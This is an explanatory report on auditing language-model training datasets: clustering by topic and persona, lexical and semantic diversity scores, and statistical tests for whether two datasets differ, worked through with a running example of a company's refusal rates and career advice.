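Human reviewers also checked Clio's output on real conversations. They judged 96% of 200 summaries and 97% of 183 cluster names to be accurate. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there.

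Other methods have produced less uniform groups. *Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning* (2026) clusters fine-tuning examples by their gradients, the changes each example would make to a model's parameters. In a manual check, 328 of 400 examples (82%) matched the main task category of their cluster.

A cluster's most central members make it look more coherent than it is. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) gave GPT-4.1 four sentences from one cluster and one from another, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It succeeded about 94% of the time when the four came from the centre of the cluster, but only 72–77% of the time when they were random members. To learn what a cluster contains, auditors should therefore read random members, even if the tool displays the most typical ones.

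### A preference dataset by topic

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, applied a similar pipeline to 135,634 judgements from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt. They studied the data as the basis of a leaderboard, but it has the same form as preference data for training. GPT-5 mini described the topic of each prompt, k-means sorted the embedded descriptions into 400 clusters, and GPT-5.2 proposed broader categories. These categories were too uneven in scope, so the researchers manually added 10% of the broader categories and reassigned 13% of the clusters.

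About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software development. Over 1,000 were bare greetings such as "hi there", and people picked a winner in 79% of those cases, although the two answers often barely differed. The question of how many r's are in "strawberry" appeared 205 times. A developer training on the data would probably want to remove most of the greetings and strawberry questions, which are hard to notice in a random sample of 100.

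Refusals and one-sided answers were also unevenly spread. Of 2,316 responses to disputed political and historical questions, 22 (about 1%) were refusals, and at least 17 of those concerned Chinese politics or history. The share of answers that took a side ranged from 5.7% for predictions to 21.5% for value judgements, such as which country is right in a conflict.

Reviewers can also group data by features other than topic. Murray and colleagues clustered attributes of prompts to trace a model's failures to its training data. Bhalla and colleagues clustered preference pairs using the features of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a text's representation into units that people can mostly describe.

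### The user and the assistant

A persona is a short description of a character, and every training example involves two characters, the user and the assistant. For example, the question "My landlord kept the deposit and I'm on nights all week, what can I do?" implies a tenant who works night shifts, while the answer might sound like a friendly neighbour or a formal legal adviser. If an auditor gives a model the whole exchange and asks for "the persona", the result may describe the user, the assistant or a blend of both.

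To describe the user, the model should read only the prompt. *PersonaHate* (2026) gives GPT-4o a post from the forum 4chan and simply asks it to describe the persona who would write it. But many prompts reveal almost nothing about their writer, and a model that has to answer will guess. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) therefore tells the model to output "NULL" when a person's blog posts don't support a good description, and then checks each persona against the posts.

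A user's background and writing style are worth extracting separately. *PersonaFactory* (2026) separates them in its bank of 743,010 synthetic users, with age, occupation and education in one layer and writing style in another. Keeping them separate lets an auditor distinguish between a dataset that has no questions from nurses and one in which the nurses all write like professors.

The choices users make in preference data are also evidence about those users. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) infers personas from these choices. GPT-4o-mini matched the personas to the users' stated preferences more often than chance, but this is only weak evidence that the personas are accurate.

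Synthetic data may come with a record of the intended user. *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2024) presents a collection of a billion personas for writing varied training data. A model infers some of these personas from web texts and, according to The Decoder, others from their relationships to existing personas. GPT-4o also wrote some of the prompts in the Tülu 3 data from personas. If the supplier has kept the personas, an auditor can compare them with the personas extracted from the data to measure how often the extraction is right.

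The model should identify the assistant's character from the response, ignoring the topic. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) describes personas at about the right level of detail. Its "warm" assistant is conversational and cares how the person feels, while its "impersonal" one gives no opinions and skips greetings and compliments. An auditor who prefers a fixed list could borrow roles from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which defines 275 of them, from gamer to oracle. The paper also uses a judge to score how fully a response expresses each role.

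Character also includes what an answer treats as important. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) extracted the values that Claude's responses stated or demonstrated in hundreds of thousands of conversations, and sorted 3,307 of them into a taxonomy. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the example of a parent who asks how to look after a new baby, where the answer may prioritize caution or convenience.

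An auditor can then embed and cluster the two sets of descriptions separately, as with topics. Cross-tabulating the two sets of clusters shows whether the assistant treats some users differently, for instance by answering students warmly and pensioners formally.

### Measuring the mixture

The simplest measure is a cluster's share, the fraction of texts it contains. Entropy summarises how evenly the texts are spread over the clusters. For shares p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

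H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The effective number of clusters, 2 to the power of the entropy H, is the number of equally large clusters that would have the same entropy. The company's questions fall into three groups, with shares of 10%, 10% and 80%, but their entropy is 0.92, so the effective number is 1.9. If a single model wrote all the answers in one voice, the effective number of assistant personas would be close to 1.

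Entropy ignores which clusters are large. A dataset with 80% medical questions and 10% of each other type would also have an effective number of 1.9. To compare the shares themselves, auditors can use the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the candidate's shares P and the reference's shares Q:

JSD = H(M) − ½ [H(P) + H(Q)]

M is the average of the two sets of shares. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the datasets have no cluster in common.

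Both datasets need the same clusters for this. An auditor can pool them before clustering, or use a fixed list. In *ClusterFusion* (2025), a model proposes topics from a sample and then assigns every record to one of them. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, had Llama 3.3 70B sort two SFT datasets, Tülu 3 and SmolTalk, into 12 set categories. These are the approximate shares, with several categories combined:

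| Category | Tülu 3 | SmolTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 36% | 23% |
| Coding | 15% | 13% |
| Editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice | 10% | 30% |
| Everything else | 39% | 34% |

The effective numbers are close (3.5 and 3.8) and the divergence is only 0.05, even though the third category is three times as large in SmolTalk. That category accounts for about three quarters of the divergence, so auditors should check each cluster's contribution as well as the total.

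With many clusters and few texts, a divergence of 0.05 could be due to chance. Two random samples of 2,000 texts from the same dataset, spread over 400 equal clusters, would have a divergence of about 0.07 on average. The divergence between two random halves of the reference gives a baseline for real comparisons.

The reference for user personas may be a population. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) contains 6 million synthetic personas whose traits follow US Census distributions. It would be a reasonable reference for a product meant for the whole American public, but less so for one meant for programmers.

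None of these measures would detect the change in the company's refusals. Both versions contain the same questions, so the divergence between their topics is 0. The auditor has to compute the change in refusal rate within each cluster and multiply it by the cluster's share of the questions. Hazardous questions contribute −2.5 percentage points to the change in the overall rate, medical questions contribute +2.5, and the rest contribute nothing. Sorting the clusters by the absolute value of their contribution puts hazardous and medical questions at the top.

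Rates by cluster can also reveal errors in the labels. Tamkin and colleagues compared the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers with Claude's own ratings of how concerning each conversation was. The two broadly agreed across clusters (correlation 0.71), but the classifiers often wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. A sudden rise in refusals in one cluster may also be a mistake by the judge, so an auditor should read some of the answers before reporting it.

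### When the clusters mislead

Clusters depend partly on choices unrelated to the data. *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models* (2025) notes that BERTopic can give different results across runs with the same settings, because UMAP and HDBSCAN introduce variation. Egger (2026), in *TriTopic*, reports that standard tools often reach an adjusted Rand index of only about 0.72 between runs. This index is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than chance. Egger was presenting a rival tool, so the comparison may be unfavorable to BERTopic. Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable, but a different seed may still produce different groups.

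The choice of embedding also affects which topics reviewers find. Jiang, Liu and Fisher (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Structural Topic Models and BERTopic*, clustered 14,238 survey answers, over a third of which had five words or fewer. Switching to an embedding with four times as many dimensions changed the main topics and left more answers out of the clusters. Adding the survey question to each answer before embedding it produced more coherent topics, and this is an easy improvement for any dataset with short prompts or responses.

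BERTopic can leave a large part of the data without a topic, as outliers. These made up 27–41% of the answers in tests by Jiang and colleagues, and an average of 19% of documents in Egger's. An auditor should report a refusal rate for the outliers as well, since they are likely to include unusual requests.

There is no correct number of clusters. Jung and colleagues tried six values of k from 100 to 600. More clusters gave more specific descriptions but left fewer votes in each, which made models harder to tell apart, so they chose 400 as a compromise. They also compared which prompts each run placed in topics where the ranking of models differed most, or least, from the overall ranking. The runs agreed on 86% of prompts (a kappa of 0.71). A finding that holds across several seeds and values of k deserves more trust than the boundaries of any one cluster.

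Cluster names can also mislead reviewers, because a plausible name may fit a cluster's typical members and misdescribe the rest. *Balancing Complexity and Informativeness in LLM-Based Clustering* (2025) tests names by asking a model to match texts to them, and the matching fails when two names are too similar. *From Tags to Trees* (2026) has a judge check whether each broader name covers the clusters beneath it. Neither check will reveal that a cluster contains opposite views on the same topic. This happened in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, where sentences with opposite sentiments ended up in the same cluster.

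The most serious problem for an audit is that small groups get merged into larger ones. If k is too low, the hazardous and medical questions might form a single cluster called "Questions about drugs and chemicals". Its refusal rate would be 24% in both versions: (45% + 3%) / 2 in the first and (20% + 28%) / 2 in the second. The breakdown would then hide the changes as completely as the overall rate does. If only a fifth of the questions in each cluster belonged in the other, the 25-point changes would shrink to 15 points.

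Very rare content may not form its own cluster. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio isn't suited to finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a pattern is absent. Small clusters also need enough labeled answers. If a judge labels 2,000 random answers, a topic with a 1% share will supply only about 20, and a 25% refusal rate among those would have a margin of error of 19 percentage points either way. Auditors can avoid this by sampling a minimum number of answers from every cluster, then weighting each cluster by its share of the dataset when they calculate the overall rate.

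Once clustering has revealed a type of question that matters, the auditor can define it as an attribute in a rubric, such as "asks for help with something hazardous", instead of relying on the cluster's boundaries. A judge can then apply that attribute to every prompt in both datasets. People can check a sample of the judge's labels to estimate its sensitivity and specificity, as they would for refusals.

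## What do diversity scores show about a dataset?

A diversity score is a single number for how much the answers in a dataset repeat one another. Comparing topics can't show whether the company's new answers are more repetitive than the earlier ones, because answers can be spread evenly over many topics and still all use the same few phrases.

There is little agreement on what a diversity score should count. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models and found no shared definition of diversity for text. The researchers judged diversity by impression, after reading anything from a handful to hundreds of outputs. One had asked a model for stories about a boy and his pet. The plots varied, but the boy was always Joe and the dog was always Fido, and she wasn't sure whether that made the stories similar. At least five of the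 13 used models to write datasets, where uniform output was a serious problem.

### Scoring four short answers

Two invented sets each contain four answers to a question about whether to keep a secure job or join a start-up. The stock set repeats two sentences, using each twice: "Keep the secure job" and "Join a young start-up". The reworded set gives one recommendation in four ways: "Keep the secure job", "Choose a steady post", "Pick that safe role" and "Take this permanent position".

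The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It is 8/16 = 0.5 for the stock set and 16/16 = 1 for the reworded set. Distinct-n is the same ratio for sequences of n words. Each answer contains three two-word sequences, so distinct-2 is 6/12 = 0.5 for the stock set and 12/12 = 1 for the reworded set.

Self-BLEU is based on BLEU, a machine translation measure that compares two texts by the word sequences they share, usually up to four words long. BLEU is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no words in common. Self-BLEU averages it over all pairs in the dataset. In the stock set, two of the six pairs are identical and the other four score 0, so its Self-BLEU is 2/6 = 0.33. Some researchers instead compare each text with all the others at once. Each stock answer then matches its copy, and the score is 1. An auditor has to report which version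 they used.

The compression ratio is the size of the text divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip, which replaces a repeated passage with a short pointer to the earlier copy. Four sentences are too short for gzip to work well, but a simplified compressor shows the idea. The stock set has 84 characters. If a pointer takes three characters, the compressor stores the two sentences once (20 and 22 characters) and adds two pointers, for a total of 48 characters and a ratio of 84/48 = 1.75. The reworded set has no repeated words, so its ratio is 1. Some reports give the inverse. *CurLL* (Kalyan, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) lists 31–36% for its synthetic dataset, which corresponds to ratios of about 2.8 to 3.3.

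Auditors can also replace each word with its part of speech before compressing. All eight answers then become "verb, determiner, adjective, noun", which shows that the reworded set has a single sentence pattern. With two-letter tags, each set shrinks from 44 characters to 20, a ratio of 2.2.

Self-repetition detects longer copied passages. For every four-word sequence in a text, it counts the other texts that contain the sequence, then adds up the counts, adds 1 and takes the logarithm. The dataset's score is the average over its texts. Each stock answer has one four-word sequence, which occurs in one other answer, so the score is ln(1 + 1) = 0.69. The reworded set scores ln(1) = 0.

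The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), estimates how many truly different texts a dataset contains. It resembles the effective number of clusters but needs no clusters, only a similarity between every two texts. These similarities form a table K with n rows and n columns. The score is

Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n, the factors by which the table stretches the vectors whose direction it preserves. They add up to 1, as shares do.

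If similarity means overlap in wording, identical answers have a similarity of 1 and answers with no words in common have a similarity of 0. The rows of K for the stock set are then (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Multiplying K/4 by the vectors (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) halves them, and multiplying it by (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) gives zero, so the eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0. The score is exp(ln 2) = 2. Any two pairs of identical texts score 2 if the pairs have nothing in common. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) gives the extremes as n when all n texts are completely different, as in the reworded set, and 1 when all are the same.

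| Score | More diverse if | Stock set | Reworded set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | higher | 0.5 | 1 |
| Distinct-2 | higher | 0.5 | 1 |
| Self-BLEU, averaged over pairs | lower | 0.33 | 0 |
| Compression ratio (simplified) | lower | 1.75 | 1 |
| Compression ratio of parts of speech (simplified) | lower | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Self-repetition | lower | 0.69 | 0 |
| Vendi score, word overlap | higher | 2 | 4 |

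### Which scores to report

Many of these scores measure nearly the same thing. Shaib and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, compared them on summaries that six models wrote for 500 articles from each of two news collections. The compression ratio correlated moderately or strongly with most other scores that count repeated words. Self-repetition correlated only moderately with the rest, and Self-BLEU only weakly. Shaib and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the compression ratio, for both words and parts of speech, along with self-repetition and Self-BLEU. The part-of-speech compression ratio revealed the most differences between human and model summaries.

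Scores that compare every pair of texts become slow on large datasets. For about 50,000 instructions, Shaib and colleagues estimated running times of 48 to 800 hours and left these scores out. Scoring a random sample of 2,000 of the company's 20,000 answers would reduce the number of pairs from about 200 million to about 2 million.

Averages over pairs also hide duplicates. Suppose each of the 20,000 answers was identical to exactly one other and shared nothing with the rest. Self-BLEU would be 1/19,999, almost zero, although half of the dataset is redundant. But the Vendi score would be 10,000 instead of 20,000, and self-repetition would be high.

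Text length distorts most of the scores because longer texts have more chances to reuse words. In the study by Shaib and colleagues, full news articles, which averaged 452 words, had a compression ratio of 2.62, while the first three sentences of the same articles had a ratio of 2.37. The openings scored as more diverse because they were shorter. When Shaib and colleagues cut all texts about the same story to the same length, both ratios were 2.27.

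Controlling for length can reverse how datasets rank on diversity. Among five instruction datasets that Shaib and colleagues scored, Dolly had the lowest compression ratio, at 2.58, compared with 2.89 for Open Assistant. With length controlled, Dolly's ratio was 2.83 and Open Assistant's was 2.37. If the company's new answers are 50% longer than the earlier ones, a higher compression ratio is expected and may not mean they are less diverse. The auditor can cut the answers in both sets to the same length, but this removes the endings, where stock phrases such as "I hope this helps" tend to occur. Scoring the last 50 words of each answer separately would capture these phrases.

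### Different words, same advice

The reworded set is more diverse by nearly every score in the table and gets the best possible value on most of them, even though all four of its answers recommend the secure job. Scores like these measure lexical diversity, which is variety in wording. Semantic diversity is variety in meaning, and auditors usually measure it with embeddings, either as the average distance between texts or as a Vendi score based on cosine similarity.

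Suppose an embedding gives a similarity of 0.9 to two answers that word the same advice differently, and 0.7 to two answers with opposite advice. The Vendi score then falls from 4 to 1.4 for the reworded set and from 2 to 1.5 for the stock set, so the stock set now scores slightly higher.

A similarity of 0.7 is realistic even for opposing answers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity of responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how they separated the ideas, compared with about 0.11 for responses to different prompts. Much of the similarity between two answers to the same prompt therefore comes from the prompt, and an auditor who treats any value above 0.7 as repetition will count many answers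 with different ideas as repetitive.

Embeddings also match human judgement only loosely. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), annotators rated 90 pairs of responses for similarity of meaning and of form. The similarity of whole-text embeddings correlated at 0.42 with the ratings of meaning. Matching the responses sentence by sentence, with the same embedding model, raised this to 0.61. The correlation with ratings of form was 0.14, too small to distinguish from zero.

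Diversity scores also depend on the formula applied to the embeddings. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread across them, and how different the topics were from one another, then checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. The most popular measure, the average distance between texts, did poorly. Graph Entropy did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the true order, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. None of the measures responded to only one of the three changes, so a higher score on any of them could mean more topics, a more even mix, or topics that are further apart.

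A dataset can score well on both lexical and semantic diversity and still have narrow content. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) compared mathematics problems from a school curriculum with problems written by six models. They replaced names and numbers with placeholders before scoring, since a new name or a different temperature makes an old problem look new. When they asked Gemini 3.5 Flash for 20 possible problems at a time, with probabilities, its Self-BLEU was 0.62 and its embedding similarity 0.48, almost the same as for the human problems (0.60 and 0.48). They also had a judge label each problem by type. Across the models, prompts designed to increase variety still produced 64% plain calculation problems, compared with 49% in the curriculum. Problems in which pupils analyse someone's reasoning or connect two representations remained rare.

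### How varied is model-written text?

In the study by Tan and colleagues, models given ordinary prompts were much more repetitive than people. Their Self-BLEU was 78% higher than the human figure and their embedding similarity 51% higher, averaged over mathematics problems and comments on pupils' essays. The mathematics comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because curriculum writers try not to repeat themselves and Tan and colleagues removed duplicates from the human problems, while the models wrote each problem without seeing the others. The essay comments are a fairer test, since 61 teachers wrote the human ones for individual pupils, and the models' Self-BLEU on them was still 45–98% higher.

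Other comparisons gave mostly similar results. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) plotted human and model answers to open-ended prompts in several languages. The model answers formed dense clusters, while the human answers were spread thinly over the same area. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), people used words more evenly than any model in two sentence-completion tasks, but in a word-association task, one Gemini 2.5 setting with more random sampling produced a more even mix than people did. On a second measure, which depends more on the most frequent words, people were average in all three tasks.

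Human baselines have become harder to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues criticise a widely cited 2025 paper on the "Artificial Hivemind", the idea that different models give the same answers, for lacking a human baseline. They tried to collect answers from crowd workers themselves, but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reviews research on what causes the loss of variety and finds that studies most consistently identify post-training. The loss seems to be growing within individual models. Qiu and colleagues compared releases from 2024 to 2026 in five model families on 25 measures. Of the 22 that changed significantly, 17 showed a model's responses to the same prompt becoming more alike. Responses from different models, however, grew further apart on 14 of the 21 measures with a significant change,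 and models differed most in their stock openings and closings. Mixing answers from several models should therefore improve a dataset's lexical diversity scores, but it may add less variety in substance, because Qiu and colleagues also found that models "say similar things in different words".

### Do the scores predict results after training?

Several groups have trained models on datasets of different diversity but equal size and similar quality, then correlated diversity scores with performance. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on 53 datasets of 10,000 examples each and tested the resulting models on two benchmarks of general chat ability. Lexical scores, including the type-token ratio, correlated only weakly with performance, since good and bad datasets had similarly rich vocabularies. Their new measure, NovelSum,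 had a correlation of 0.97. It adds up each example's distances to the others, giving the nearest ones the most weight and adjusting for crowded areas such as mathematics and code. The 0.97 may overstate how well NovelSum predicts performance, because Yang and colleagues designed it after studying where older measures failed on the same datasets, and because some of those datasets contained only 100 different examples, a defect that should be easy to detect.

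The effect of variety can also depend on whether it is in the instructions or the responses. In *From Macro to Micro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) selected fine-tuning sets of fixed size from 117,000 examples, after one model had rewritten all the responses. They varied how many different medium-frequency words and word fragments each set contained. For sets of 10,000 examples, the model trained on the most varied responses scored about 5 points higher than the one trained on the least varied, on a scale where 50 meant equal to a model trained on a random set. More variety of this kind in the instructions lowered the score by about 5 points.

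The best single predictor in that study was average response length, with a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.58 for the entropy of the responses' words and word fragments. The diversity scores may therefore have only reflected length. Li and colleagues tested this by building sets in which all responses had about 500 word fragments, and diversity still helped.

Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, trained models more than 300 times on synthetic reasoning data. The Vendi score of embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.75 with performance on unfamiliar mathematics benchmarks, and the entropy of two-word sequences had one of 0.74. The researchers also built a case where the Vendi score fails. They generated one dataset from 10,000 example problems and 100 personas, and a second from 100 example problems and 10,000 personas. The extra personas gave the second dataset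 more settings and phrasings, but its problems needed fewer kinds of reasoning. With 10,000 examples from each, the second dataset had the higher Vendi score (24.5 to 22.0) but produced a much worse model, which reached 38% of a reference model's performance, compared with 55% for the first. For this task, variety in reasoning mattered more than the variety in settings and phrasing that the embeddings captured.

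*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) used synthetic examples to train detectors of unwanted behaviour such as sycophancy. Adding a lexical diversity score to two quality scores improved predictions of the detectors' accuracy, but no correlation exceeded 0.49. Synthetic data can still be varied enough to be useful. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on synthetic mathematics problems outperformed one fine-tuned on the human-written problems used as seeds, provided the seeds were varied enough.

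These experiments support using diversity scores to choose between datasets of the same size and quality for the same task, but an auditor rarely has such a pair. The company's two versions may also differ in accuracy, tone and length, any of which could outweigh a difference in diversity. Every experiment measured only model performance, which has little to do with whether a model favours secure jobs.

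### Why variety is not balance

The stock set is repetitive but balanced, with two answers for each option, while the reworded set has varied wording but every answer favors the same option. A lexical diversity score, high or low, therefore doesn't show whether a dataset favors one option.

Diversity scores can't show which way a dataset leans, because they are calculated only from counts and similarities. The effective number of recommendations, like the effective number of clusters, depends only on each group's share of the answers, so it is the same whether 70% recommend the secure job or 70% recommend the start-up. The Vendi score also stays the same if every answer switches to the opposite advice, as long as the similarities between answers don't change.

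A score can also make a heavily concentrated dataset look varied. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 50 from each, and had a language model label what each response compared time to. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2, yet 80.5% of the responses included a river. The effective number was so high partly because 132 responses offered several metaphors to choose from. Among the responses that gave just one, the effective number was 1.9 and 85% included a river. An auditor who reports an effective number should also report the largest share and what it is a share of.

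Diversity scores are more useful for examining a lean towards one option after a judge has labelled the answers. Suppose the 600 new career answers that don't recommend the secure job all favour the start-up. The auditor can draw 600 of the 1,400 secure recommendations at random, cut all the answers to the same length and score the two groups separately. If the answers argue for the secure job in hundreds of different ways but repeat one stock paragraph for the start-up with the details changed, the dataset treats the two options unequally in a way the 70% figure doesn't show.

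## How can reviewers test whether two datasets differ?

Two samples from the same source usually differ somewhat, so a gap between a candidate dataset and its reference may be due to chance. A confidence interval can help an auditor judge whether chance explains the gap in an attribute chosen in advance. A two-sample test can also detect differences that the auditor didn't think to look for. The test assumes that both datasets come from the same distribution, which is called the null hypothesis, and computes a number that tends to grow as the datasets diverge. The p-value is the probability of getting a number at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

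### Which words differ

The simplest method is to compare word counts, but the obvious ways to rank words give poor results. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin’ Words*, compared what Democrats and Republicans said about abortion in the US Senate. When they ranked words by the difference in their share of each party's speech, common words such as "to" and "the" ranked highest. When they used ratios instead, the top of the list was mostly rare words. For example, the odds of a Republican using "April" were 7.4 times those of a Democrat, a larger ratio than for "baby" (5.4).

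Their solution adds a prior, a set of imaginary occurrences of each word, to the counts from both groups. It then divides the difference by its standard error. For a word that occurs y₁ times among the n₁ words of one dataset and y₂ times among the n₂ words of the other, the log-odds ratio is

δ = log[(y₁ + α) / (n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α)] − log[(y₂ + α) / (n₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α)]

Here α is the number of imaginary occurrences of this word, and α₀ is the total for all words. The formal name for these imaginary counts is a Dirichlet prior. In the version Monroe and colleagues call informative, the counts are proportional to how often each word occurs in general. The variance of δ is about 1/(y₁ + α) + 1/(y₂ + α), and the score is z = δ / √variance.

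Suppose each version of the company's advice dataset has 4 million words, and the prior adds 4,008 occurrences of "the", 15 of "steady" and 0.06 of "sabbatical".

| Word | New answers | Old answers | Difference per million words | Log-odds ratio, no prior | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 200,800 | 200,000 | 200 | 0.004 | 1.3 |
| steady | 900 | 600 | 75 | 0.41 | 7.6 |
| sabbatical | 6 | 0 | 1.5 | infinite | 1.1 |

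"The" ranks first by difference in shares and "sabbatical" ranks first by plain ratio, but only "steady" has a z-score beyond 1.96, the usual cut-off for significance at the 5% level. Some analysts use a fixed list to remove common words. Monroe and colleagues advise against this because such a list would remove "her", which carries political content in a debate on abortion.

A high z-score means that the word's frequency differs by more than chance would usually produce. It doesn't explain the difference, since "steady" could describe jobs in one dataset and relationships in the other. The formula also treats every word as a separate random draw, so a dozen uses of "steady" in one answer count as twelve independent pieces of evidence, and z-scores tend to be too high. Reviewers can avoid this by counting the answers that contain the word instead of every use of it.

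### Distances between embeddings

Word counts can miss a change in meaning if the answers express it in many different ways. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) describe in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, compares whole embeddings instead. It needs a kernel, a function k that gives the similarity of two texts. For m texts x from one dataset and n texts y from the other, the estimate is

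MMD² = [1 / m(m − 1)] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / n(n − 1)] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2 / mn) Σᵢ,ⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is the average similarity within the first dataset, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them. If those averages are 0.62, 0.60 and 0.60, MMD² is 0.62 + 0.60 − 1.20 = 0.02. The estimate can fall slightly below zero when the datasets are the same.

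The choice of kernel determines which differences the test can detect. With a Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions of embeddings are identical. Cosine similarity detects fewer differences because it reduces MMD² to the squared distance between the two datasets' average embeddings, with each embedding first scaled to length 1. A dataset of lukewarm answers could have the same average as a dataset in which some answers enthusiastically recommend one option and others enthusiastically recommend another, and the test would find no difference between them.

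An MMD² of 0.02 means little until the auditor knows what chance would produce. A permutation test provides this, and *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) sets out the steps. The auditor pools all the texts, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates MMD². After R shuffles,

p = (1 + number of shuffles with MMD² at least as large as the real one) / (R + 1)

If the observed difference is 0.02 and 3 of 999 shuffles produce a difference at least that large, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.004. When both datasets answer the same questions, the auditor should instead toss a coin for each question to decide whether to swap its two answers between the datasets, so that each dataset keeps one answer to every question.

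Shuffling labels takes longer than calculating the p-value with a formula, but it is safer on real text. *ASK-NN* (2026) tested a different statistic on embeddings of human-written and machine-written texts. The rate of false alarms could differ from the intended level when the study used a theoretical formula, so it also evaluated a version that shuffles labels.

A significant MMD doesn't identify what differs, but auditors can use the same similarities to find texts worth reading. Gretton and colleagues define a witness function, which is a text's average similarity to the first dataset minus its average similarity to the second. The texts with the highest and lowest values come from the regions where the datasets differ most. The main drawback is computing time, because 40,000 answers form 800 million pairs. To reduce it, auditors can use a random sample or a faster approximation.

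A nonsignificant result is weak evidence that the datasets match. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) points out that a test on embedding similarities detects only differences that appear in those similarities. If the embedding places "take the job" and "don't take the job" close together, a change from one to the other will be hard to detect.

### Training a classifier to tell them apart

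An auditor can train a classifier to tell two datasets apart without choosing in advance which properties to compare. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure. The auditor labels each text with its dataset, shuffles the texts, and sets some aside. The auditor then trains the classifier on the rest and uses it to predict the source of each held-out text. If the datasets come from the same distribution, its accuracy should be close to 50%, with a standard error of √(1/(4n)) for n held-out texts.

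Suppose a classifier correctly identifies the version for 56% of 2,000 held-out answers, half from each version. The standard error is √(1/8,000) = 0.0112, so the result is 0.06 / 0.0112 = 5.4 standard errors above chance. The p-value is about 4 in 100 million.

The accuracy also gives a minimum size for the difference. The total variation distance between two datasets is the largest gap in rates that any attribute could show, including attributes that nobody could put into words. The best possible classifier has an accuracy of

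½ + ½ × total variation distance

A real classifier can't do better than this, so an accuracy of 56% implies a distance of at least about 2 × 0.56 − 1 = 0.12. After allowing for sampling error, the 95% lower bound is about 0.08. The classifier's label is an attribute with such a gap, because the share of answers labeled "new" is 12 percentage points higher among the new answers than among the old ones.

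The test can easily miss the company's problem. Recommendations of the secure job make up 7% of all the new answers and 5% of the old ones. By the same relation, a classifier that relied on this difference alone would be right 51% of the time. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for the power of the test implies that an auditor would need about 15,500 held-out texts for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% level, compared with about 430 if the accuracy were 56%. Among answers to the career questions alone, the rates are 70% and 50%, so the accuracy could reach 60%. On 2,000 held-out answers, an accuracy of 60% is almost nine standard errors above chance.

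Mansour and Heckel (2024) explain in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* that when two datasets draw on the same sources in different proportions, a classifier will assign many texts to the wrong dataset even if it can recognise every source perfectly. Low accuracy therefore doesn't rule out a very important difference in the mix of sources.

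Accuracy near 50% may also mean that the classifier is too weak. Mansour and Heckel trained a classifier with 160 million parameters to separate answers by GPT-4o from answers by DeepSeek-V3 to the same prompts. It was right 51.3% of the time, close to guessing. A classifier built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was right 70% of the time.

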